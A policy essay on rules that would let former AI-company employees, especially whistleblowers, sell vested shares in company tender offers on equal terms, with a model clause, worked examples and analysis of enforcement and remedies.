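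Experts disagree about whether a US law should also protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if other channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would exclude classified information. The two versions of Ganz and Koch's guide differ on this point. In the PDF, they do not recommend protecting public disclosure, because no US law has done so. In the web version, they write that an excellent bill would include this protection, at least for imminent dangers.

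Conditions of this kind make sense for confidential information, which the company has a legitimate interest in keeping private. They make much less sense for someone who criticises the company without revealing any, so an equal-access rule should protect her without requiring her to complain to a regulator first. Similarly, the Right to Warn signatories wanted companies to allow open criticism that respects trade secrets, but accepted that people should release confidential information only after other processes had failed.

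### Reasonable belief and bad motives

"Good faith" can suggest that a reporter needs pure motives, which would make her easy for the company to attack. An engineer passed over for promotion may be angry with her manager and also right about the missing safety tests. Ganz and Koch would therefore protect a report regardless of motive, as long as a reasonable person with similar expertise, in the same circumstances, would have believed it.

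Suppose the engineer finds no record of the tests and reports that the company skipped them, when in fact another team ran them and stored the results elsewhere. Her belief was reasonable if she had no access to the other team's files, but probably not if she could have checked in five minutes and chose not to. Because reporters are compared with people of similar expertise, a safety researcher also has to be more careful than an office manager who overhears the same conversation.

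Companies may worry that people will make weak claims just to get into a share sale. Requiring reporters to reasonably believe their claims rules out invented claims but not weak ones, which can still be reasonable. A reporter's incentive to make a weak claim depends on what they gain from it.

The rule can largely remove the incentive for weak claims by guaranteeing reporters only the terms they would have had without the report. If it guaranteed them the same terms as current staff, and a company invited only current staff to sell, a former engineer could turn a report into a chance to sell $400,000 of stock that other former employees couldn't sell. Under the narrower guarantee, however, a company may still exclude a critic by excluding everyone who has left.

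### What equal terms include

The rule would have to give good-faith reporters the same invitation, price, sales limit, date and information as other holders, and the same cutback if the offer is oversubscribed. A company that equalises only some of these terms can still do reporters a lot of harm through the others, as OpenAI could with its priority for current staff.

The company should invite everyone on the same day, because some offers now close after ten business days. A former employee who hears about an offer a week late may not have time to get tax advice. Former employees should also see the same accounts and risk warnings as current staff, under the same promise of confidentiality.

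Requiring every seller to sign the same terms isn't enough. A company could make all sellers, including current staff, promise never to criticise it, which would burden critics far more than people with no criticism to make. The rule therefore has to limit the required documents to those needed to transfer the shares, pay the seller and withhold tax, plus confidentiality for the offer documents. The buyer may reasonably want a written assurance that the seller owns the shares, but neither the buyer nor the company needs her to give up a claim for unfair dismissal to complete the purchase.

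A company might try to avoid the rule by replacing its tender offer with private purchases from people it likes. The drafter can prevent most of this by treating connected purchases as a single sale once they involve, say, ten people within a year. The separate sales that companies arrange for their leaders typically involve fewer than five people, so most of those could continue. A company could still buy from nine favourites each year. A lower threshold would catch more of these deals, but it would make it harder to help one employee who urgently needs cash.

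### A closed list of exclusions

SpaceX and OpenAI both wrote grounds for exclusion loose enough to apply to almost any critic. An equal-access rule needs to list the permitted grounds and forbid all others.

The list of permitted reasons for exclusion can be short. A company must be able to exclude someone whose sale would break the law, for example because of sanctions or a foreign securities rule. It can also require a minimum period of service or ownership, as Anthropic did, provided the same period applies to everyone. It can exclude a holder who refuses to sign the ordinary sale papers, since it can't transfer her shares without them. It must also obey a court or arbitrator that orders it to block a sale.

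Suspected theft is harder to write a rule for, because a company that could exclude people on an accusation alone could accuse its critics. The rule could instead let the accused person sell and have a third party hold the disputed money for a short time, and for longer only if a court or arbitrator agreed. The rule also needs an exception for whistleblowers, because a company might call it theft when someone gives confidential internal test results to a regulator. US trade secret law already protects people who confidentially give secrets to officials to report suspected lawbreaking, but it does not cover reports of dangers that are legal.

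Outside investors may also object to buying from a particular person, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit or dislike what she has said. They receive the same stock whoever sells it, and the seller's promise that the shares are hers covers most of the legal risk. The company controls transfers of its stock, so the rule can forbid it to arrange a sale that excludes someone at a buyer's request. The rule can't force an investor to buy, but one who wants $600 million of stock is unlikely to abandon the deal over one person's $400,000.

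### Protecting reporters or every holder

The drafter also has to decide whether to protect only reporters or everyone with vested equity. If the rule covers only reporters, someone has to judge whether a person's statement qualifies, whether her belief was reasonable and whether the company excluded her because of it. Covering every holder avoids these judgments, and the all-holders rule for listed companies already works this way.

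| | Reporters only | Every vested holder |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must judge | The report, the belief and the company's motive | Whether an exclusion on the list applies |
| Can the company exclude all former staff? | Yes, unless it does so to punish a report | No |
| Is someone who joins a rival for higher pay protected? | No | Yes |
| Does a critic know in advance that she can sell? | Often not | Yes, if the company holds a sale |

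A rule that covers all former staff would reduce how much stock current employees can sell by more than a rule that covers only good-faith reporters. Suppose the buyers will spend $600 million and current staff offer the same amount. If former staff offer another $150 million, a proportional cutback reduces every order to 80%, so a current employee who wanted to sell $400,000 of stock sells only $320,000. If the company has to admit only three reporters with $400,000 each, the same employee sells about $800 less than they wanted.

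That difference strengthens the objection that companies will hold fewer offers. A company that runs an offer mainly to reward its current staff gets less for its money if former staff take up a fifth of the offer. The wording of the rule can't fully resolve this objection, because neither a statute nor a contract is likely to force a company to hold an offer.

But large AI companies have strong reasons to keep holding tender offers. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026) describes them as a form of compensation. It reports that the payments company Stripe held another in February 2026 and that Decagon, a startup less than three years old, held its first in March. A company that stopped would risk losing staff to rivals that continued. A small startup has less money to spare, so a legislature might reasonably exempt it from the rule.

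Covering every holder also protects people with no claim to special treatment, such as a researcher who leaves for a rival that doubled her salary. She has not warned anyone about a problem, but she earned her vested shares before she left. The rule weakens the company's leverage over its staff, and people who think companies should be able to use pay already earned to discourage resignations will object to that.

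For a large AI company, a rule covering every holder seems better than one covering only reporters. People deciding whether to speak need to know what will happen to their shares, and under a reporters-only rule, they can't know until someone has judged their report. The broader rule is probably harder to pass as a law, though. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that whistleblower protection has been less controversial than one might expect, and that prominent opponents of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, approved of SB 53. A rule that also helps people who leave for better pay might lose some of that support. A company could adopt the broader rule without waiting for a legislature.

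### An illustrative clause

The following wording is an illustration for a stock agreement. It covers every vested holder.

1. In every company-run sale, the Company will let each holder of vested equity sell on equal terms, whether or not the person who earned it still works for the Company. Equal terms means the same invitation, price, sales limit, date, information and cutback.
2. A company-run sale is any purchase, or group of connected purchases within twelve months, that the Company makes or arranges from ten or more holders who earned their equity by working for it or received it from someone who did. A round of donations to charity also counts.
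3. The Company may require only the papers needed to confirm ownership, transfer the shares, pay the seller and withhold tax, and a promise to keep the offer documents confidential.
4. The Company may exclude a holder only if the law forbids the sale, if the holder has not met a minimum period of service or ownership that applies to everyone, if the holder refuses to sign the papers in paragraph 3, or if a court or arbitrator orders it.
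5. If the Company claims that a holder stole from it, a third party may hold the proceeds, up to the amount claimed, for 30 days, and for longer only if a court or arbitrator agrees. A protected report is not theft.
6. The Company may require a holder who works for a competitor to sell separately, at the same price and within 30 days of the main sale.
7. The Company will not cancel vested equity or force anyone to sell it.
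8. A protected report describes a breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, that the reporter reasonably believes to be real. She may make it to a manager, a public official or a member of Congress. She may also make it in public, but may include confidential information only if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent, and only as much as she needs to explain the danger.

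To protect only reporters, the drafter could replace the first sentence of paragraph 1. In the new sentence, the Company would promise not to exclude a holder, or offer them worse terms, because someone made a protected report, criticised the Company's handling of risks without revealing confidential information, refused to give up the right to do either, or seemed likely to do so.

### Four people who want to sell

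Suppose four former employees each hold 50,000 vested shares. The company runs a tender offer at $40 a share and lets each holder sell up to 20% of their vested shares, so on equal terms each could sell $400,000 of stock.

An engineer told her manager that the company had skipped safety tests. Three months later it dismissed her, citing poor performance. Under the clause, she can sell her shares without anyone having to decide why she lost her job. Under the reporters-only version, if the company invites only current staff, she has to show that it dismissed her for the report and that she would otherwise still work there.

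Neither version compensates her for unvested stock. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. On those figures, an engineer who loses her job loses roughly $245,000 to $317,000 of equity for each year she would have stayed. An equal-access rule can't make up this loss, but Gitau and colleagues' proposal to double back pay, with equity included, would help.

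A policy researcher left on good terms and later told a newspaper that the company's published safety plan was too weak. He used only public documents. The clause lets him sell his shares whether or not anyone agrees with his argument. The reporters-only version would protect him too, but only because it has a separate provision for criticism that reveals nothing confidential. Without that provision, he would have to persuade a judge that a weak plan is a specific danger. If a drafter copied the list of recipients from the federal bill, his interview wouldn't count.

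Suppose a safety researcher now works for a competitor and has publicly accused her old company of hiding a dangerous test result. She may have mixed motives, since her new employer benefits from the accusation. Under the clause, she can sell regardless of her motives, though the company may make her do so separately. Under the reporters-only version, the company would say that it excluded her because of her new job. That would be hard to believe if the company had invited other people who work for competitors. If it had excluded all of them, she would probably lose, even if everything she said was true.

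The last of the four copied the company's training code and took it to a new employer. He also gave a regulator internal records of a failed safety test. The company claims $5 million for the code. Under the clause he can sell, but a third party holds the whole $400,000 for 30 days. A court then decides whether to extend the hold, but if the company never brings its evidence to a court or arbitrator, he receives the money. The company can't base its claim on the safety records, because giving them to the regulator was a protected report, but that report doesn't excuse him for taking the code.

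## How could such a rule be enforced?

A company that wrongly stops a former employee from selling shares may not have to pay damages until years later. William Brown ran Matterport, which makes 3D models of buildings, until 2018 and held almost 1.4 million of its shares. In 2019, while the company was still private, he approached possible buyers. The new chief executive asked him to pause so that the company could coordinate a sale, and management then went silent for more than a year. When Matterport went public in July 2021, it applied a 180-day lock-up to his shares.

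Brown sued on 13 July 2021. Six days later the court refused him an emergency order because he had waited too long to ask. After an expedited trial in December, the judge ruled on 10 January 2022 that the lock-up did not cover his shares. The stock had traded above $37 at the start of December, but Brown sold his for about $14 a share. In *Brown v. Matterport, Inc* (2024), Vice Chancellor Will awarded him about $79 million for the delay. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that sum in *Matterport, Inc. v. William J. Brown* (2025), nearly four years after he had sued.

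Brown's claim was large enough to justify two trials and two appeals, but an engineer who misses a chance to sell $400,000 of stock needs a quicker and cheaper way to enforce the rule.

### Four ways to bind a company

A rule in the company's own contracts would probably be the quickest to enforce. OpenAI announced its fairer terms of June 2024 as a policy, which it could later change. A company could give up that power by writing the terms into each holder's stock agreement and barring changes without the holder's written consent. Putting the terms only in the equity plan may not be enough, because boards can usually amend a plan. Courts may also refuse to enforce a promise made for nothing, so each holder should give something in return, such as a promise to keep offer documents confidential.

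A holder could then sue as soon as the company excluded her, without showing that she had reported anything. The company might try to avoid the agreement by having an affiliate buy the shares, or by swapping them for new stock with new terms, so the agreement should bind affiliates and successors and cover any replacement stock. But no company has to sign such an agreement, and the companies that most want to keep their leverage are the least likely to sign.

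A whistleblower statute would bind those companies too. Congress could add a few words to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to include access to share sales among the terms it protects. Under the bill as introduced, the engineer would have to file a complaint with the Labor Department before she could sue. The company's easiest defence would be to give a neutral reason for excluding her from the sale.

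The SEC could try to extend the all-holders rule to large private companies, but a court might strike down the extension unless Congress first gave the SEC clearer authority. The current rule rests on parts of the Securities Exchange Act that mainly cover companies with registered stock. Section 14(e) does cover private companies, but it lets the SEC make rules against fraud and manipulation, and an openly stated exclusion is neither under *Schreiber*.

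The SEC can already take a smaller step. If problems arise, its staff may modify or withdraw the April 2026 order that allows ten-day cash buybacks. They could perhaps limit the order to companies that invite every vested holder, a condition that could have applied to OpenAI's August 2026 buyback. But a company could still exclude a critic by keeping its offer open for the usual 20 business days, and the condition wouldn't affect offers funded by outside investors.

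Governments could also refuse to buy AI systems from companies that unfairly exclude people from tender offers. An agency can put such a condition in its next contract, but it may hesitate to cancel a system it relies on because one engineer was barred from selling her shares. The engineer probably couldn't enforce the condition herself. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to let health clinics sue drug makers for breaking price agreements with the government. The agency could avoid this problem by requiring the company to put the promise in its stock agreements, which shareholders can enforce. The condition would also have to cover the seller's parent company, or the parent could avoid it by selling to the government through a subsidiary.

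| Route | Who can enforce it | Likely speed | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock agreement | Each holder | Days for an emergency order, months for a trial | Never adopting it |
| Whistleblower statute | The excluded person, through the Labor Department and then a court | Up to six months before she can sue | Giving a neutral reason |
| SEC rule | The SEC, and holders if Congress lets them sue | Depends on the SEC's priorities | Buying privately from a few people |
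| Public contract | The agency that signed it | Slow, unless holders get their own right to sue | Contracting through a subsidiary |

### When the offer closes first

Suppose a company opens an offer without inviting the engineer. She reads about it in a newspaper on day 40 and complains to the Labor Department on day 60, as the proposed Act would allow.

| Calendar day | What happens |
|---|---|
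| 1 | The offer opens |
| 12 | Earliest closing for a company's cash buyback (10 business days) |
| 26 | Earliest closing if outside investors are buying (20 business days) |
| 40 | She learns of the offer |
| 60 | She complains to the Labor Department |
| 240 | She may sue in federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days |
| 339 | The department finishes, at its average pace in early 2020 |

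The last line uses the 279-day average from Law360's *Key OSHA Virus Whistleblower Insights From Watchdog Audit*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates most such complaints. Some investigations take much longer. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) checked a sample and found that 88% overran their legal deadlines, by an average of 634 days.

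OSHA's whistleblower programme has since shrunk from 145 full-time employees in 2023 to 114 in 2025, when it took on 3,352 complaints, according to Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The Department of Labor also wants to move 38 of those employees to a new office that would handle complaints unrelated to workplace safety law, presumably including those from AI whistleblowers.

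US mining law is much faster. When a miner says he was fired for raising a safety problem, officials must start investigating within 15 days, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (2009). If his complaint is "not frivolously brought", he gets his job back while the case continues. *Secretary of Labor v. Crimson Oak Grove Resources, LLC* (Jordan, Rajkovich and Baker, 2023) upheld the temporary reinstatement of John Collins, who had objected to lifting heavy loads with a small loader. He complained on 27 July 2023, and a judge ordered his reinstatement on 18 September.

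The procedure took 53 days, about twice as long as a tender offer must stay open. Even a procedure this quick would finish too late if it began when the offer opened, so an equal-access rule has to start the process earlier.

### Holding a place in the sale

The following timetable would settle most disputes before anyone can sell.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 40 days before opening | The company tells every vested holder whether she may take part, and gives anyone it excludes a written reason |
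| 30 days before | Deadline for objections |
| 25 days before | The company sends its evidence to an independent reviewer |
| 15 days before | The reviewer decides, and either side may go to court |
| Opening day | The engineer takes part, or a court order holds her place |

The early notice should not include a price or a request for shares, so that it doesn't legally start the tender offer. The reviewer could be a retired judge or an arbitrator whom the company and its former staff choose together. Under the model clause, the reviewer would only have to check whether one of the permitted grounds for exclusion applied.

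If a court needs more time to decide, it can reserve the engineer's place in the sale. She signs the transfer papers by the closing date and deposits 10,000 shares with the agent running the sale, and the company sets aside $400,000. She gets the money with interest if she wins, or her shares back if she loses. Any cutback in how many shares each seller can sell applies to her too. If outside investors are the buyers and won't wait, the company should have to buy her shares itself.

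US courts normally grant an emergency order only to prevent harm that money can't repair, and a company would argue that money can repair the harm from a missed sale. The rule therefore needs an easier test, such as the one in SB 53 for the safety staff it covers. Under that test, according to the text on FindLaw, a judge must grant appropriate relief once there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) shows that California's general whistleblower law uses the same test.

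Companies may object that a judge could order them to pay before hearing all the evidence. Collins's employer made this argument and lost. Jordan and colleagues relied on a Supreme Court ruling that an employer need not get a full hearing first. Under that ruling, the employer must still get notice of the allegations and the main evidence, and a chance to answer them in writing and meet the investigator. A wrong decision would also cost less in a share sale, because whoever pays the $400,000 receives $400,000 of stock.

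The company may sometimes have a fair reason to ask for a delay. In another mining case, according to the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, the parties agreed to waive the usual ten-day deadline for a hearing and to count any reinstatement from an earlier date. A company that wants more time to prepare could likewise get it by agreeing to hold the engineer's place.

### Proving why the company left someone out

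The notice to every vested holder would also let people challenge exclusions they might otherwise never hear about. The company should have to keep to the reason it gives in the notice. Otherwise it could tell an engineer that she hadn't worked there long enough and then, when she produced her employment records, claim it had excluded her for leaking documents.

Companies should also publish how many former employees they invited and how many they excluded on each ground. Suppose a company has 400 former employees, ten of whom have reported dangers to a regulator. It excludes 12 people, including three of those ten. If it had picked the 12 at random, it would have excluded three or more of the ten only about once in 450 sales. There might be an innocent explanation, such as the three having left too early to meet the service requirement, but the figures would justify asking the company for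 one.

The public wouldn't know who had reported, so the regulator would have to check those people's names against the full list, which the company should provide in confidence. The published figures might have to combine some grounds for exclusion, because an entry such as "one person excluded for alleged theft" could identify that person to other former employees.

The burden of proof matters too, though its effect is hard to measure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* quotes the sponsor of a 2023 bill, who said that just over 90% of retaliation claims made to the state's Labor Commissioner failed. She blamed this largely on workers having to prove the employer's motive. LegiScan's *CA SB497* (2023) records that the bill became law that October. It created the state's presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report. For share sales, a better presumption would cover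 the first two sales after a report, however long the company waits to hold them.

Few people win at the Labor Department, even under Sarbanes-Oxley, which gives employees an easier burden of proof. The National Whistleblower Center notes that the proposed AI bill follows the same procedure. The table totals OSHA figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023.

| Outcome of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints | Number | Share |
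|---|---|---|
| Department found for the employee | 9 | 1% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Moved to court | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |
| Total | 803 | |

Someone deciding whether to report a danger would see that the department had found in favor of only nine people in six years. Many of the dismissed complaints may have been weak or outside the law, and some settlements may have been generous. Under a rule that covers every vested holder, the engineer would need to show only that she owned vested stock and wasn't invited. The company would then have to prove that it had a permitted reason for excluding her.

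### What the company should owe

Suppose the engineer proves, a year after the offer, that the company should have let her sell 10,000 shares at $40. The most direct remedy is to make the company buy them at that price, with interest. At 5.25%, the rate in Brown's case, she would get $421,000 before tax. Whether she would want this remedy depends on how the share price has changed since the offer.

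| | Price fell to $20 | Price rose to $80 |
|---|---|---|
| She sells at $40, with interest | $421,000 | $421,000 |
| She keeps the 10,000 shares | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Better for her | Selling | Keeping |

The engineer should make this choice. If the company chose, it would refuse to buy after the price had fallen. After a rise, it would insist on paying $421,000 for shares worth $800,000, and so profit from breaking the rule.

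Letting her choose a year later gives her an advantage, since her colleagues had to decide without knowing the future price. If $20 and $80 were equally likely, a colleague who kept 10,000 shares could expect them to be worth $500,000. The engineer could expect about $610,000, because she would sell at the offer price if the shares had fallen and keep them if they had risen. This seems an acceptable consequence of breaking the rule, and it gives the company a reason to correct a mistake quickly. The rule should limit the advantage by giving her perhaps 20 business days to choose once she has the offer documents. Holding a place for her in the offer removes the advantage, because she has to decide at the same time as everyone else.

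Delaware's courts use a similar measure of damages for shareholders whom a company wrongly stops from selling. In *Duncan v. TheraTx, Incorporated* (2001), Chief Justice Veasey considered a health company that broke a merger agreement by blocking some holders' sales for more than five months in 1995. The court measured damages as the highest price during a short period at the start of the block, when the holders could have sold, minus the average price for a reasonable time after the block ended. The trial court had put that high price at $19.75, and the stock was at $13.375 when the block ended. If the average stayed near that level, each holder was owed about $6.38 a share.

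The holders did not have to prove that they would have sold, because they had lost the freedom to choose. That would help the engineer, who might struggle to prove she would have sold if invited. Veasey also held that anyone who kept her shares after the block ended took the risk of later price changes.

Under this method, the excluded holder in the tender offer keeps her shares and gets $200,000 if the price falls to $20. If the price rises to $80, she gets no damages. The result is close to letting her choose, but a court would probably add interest only on the $200,000 of damages, or $10,500. A purchase at the tender price would carry interest on the whole $400,000, or $21,000, which is fairer because she went without the whole sum for a year.

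Courts don't always use the highest price. Brown asked for $134 million on that basis, but Will used the average price, partly because detailed records showed when Brown would have traded and partly because Matterport's only offence was a bylaw with a loophole. A company that had punished a whistleblower would deserve less sympathy. The choice of method also matters less in a tender offer, where everyone sells at one price.

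If the engineer keeps her shares, she should be allowed to sell more of them in the next offer. If she had been invited to both offers, she could have sold 10,000 shares in the first and 8,000 in the second, so the rule should let her sell 18,000 next time instead of the usual 10,000. At $80 a share, she could raise $1.44 million instead of $800,000.

She may have other losses. If she had to keep a $340,000 loan at 10% for another year, the rule could let her claim the $34,000 she paid in interest instead of the ordinary $21,000. She may also owe more tax, because cash damages may count as ordinary income, whereas the profit on a real sale is usually a capital gain. If she pays 50% instead of 30% on $200,000 of damages, she owes an extra $40,000. The company would have to pay her $80,000 to cover that, since she would also owe 50% tax on the additional payment. A purchase at the tender price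 usually avoids the extra tax.

None of these remedies does much to deter a company, because it mostly pays what it should have paid in the first place. If only one in four excluded people found out and sued, exclusion would remain worthwhile until the company owed each person who sued four times her loss. Mandatory notice would let nearly everyone find out, so a smaller penalty might be enough. The proposed Act's double back pay could serve as a model, and would give the engineer $400,000 for a $200,000 loss.

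Fixed fines can be too small to deter a company. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), and only the state's attorney general can seek them. OpenAI spent about 7,000 times that amount on its August 2026 buyback. A fine for each excluded person, set as a multiple of the value of the stock they could have sold, would increase with the harm.

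### Arbitration, secrecy and cost

Private arbitration could weaken the rule. It can be fast, since some arbitration bodies can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or so, which suits a dispute that has to end before an offer closes. But arbitrators usually decide in private, so one former employee may never learn that another won on the same facts. A company that appears repeatedly before the same arbitrators also has an advantage over someone who appears once.

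The rule could let arbitrators decide quickly who takes part in a sale, while leaving the excluded person free to sue for damages in court. A contract can include these terms, and the proposed Act would stop companies from forcing whistleblowers into arbitration. An SEC rule would need help from Congress to preserve the right to sue in court, because the Supreme Court has since 1987 let companies enforce agreements to arbitrate claims under the Securities Exchange Act.

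Some secrecy is reasonable. The company can show a reviewer evidence of theft without publishing it, and a whistleblower may not want her former colleagues to know that she went to a regulator. A settlement can also keep the amount private. But it shouldn't stop the engineer from telling the regulator that the company excluded her, or let the company leave her out of its published figures.

Large companies could easily afford the reviews. If ten people objected before a $600 million sale and each review cost $15,000, the company would pay $150,000, or 0.025% of the sale. Delay is a more serious problem. The SEC shortened some offers partly to reduce exposure to market swings, and 40 days' notice would keep thousands of employees waiting for their money. A company could avoid most of that delay by telling each holder every January whether she may join any sale that year, and by reopening the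 question only if something changed. Most disputes would then end before the company set a sale date.
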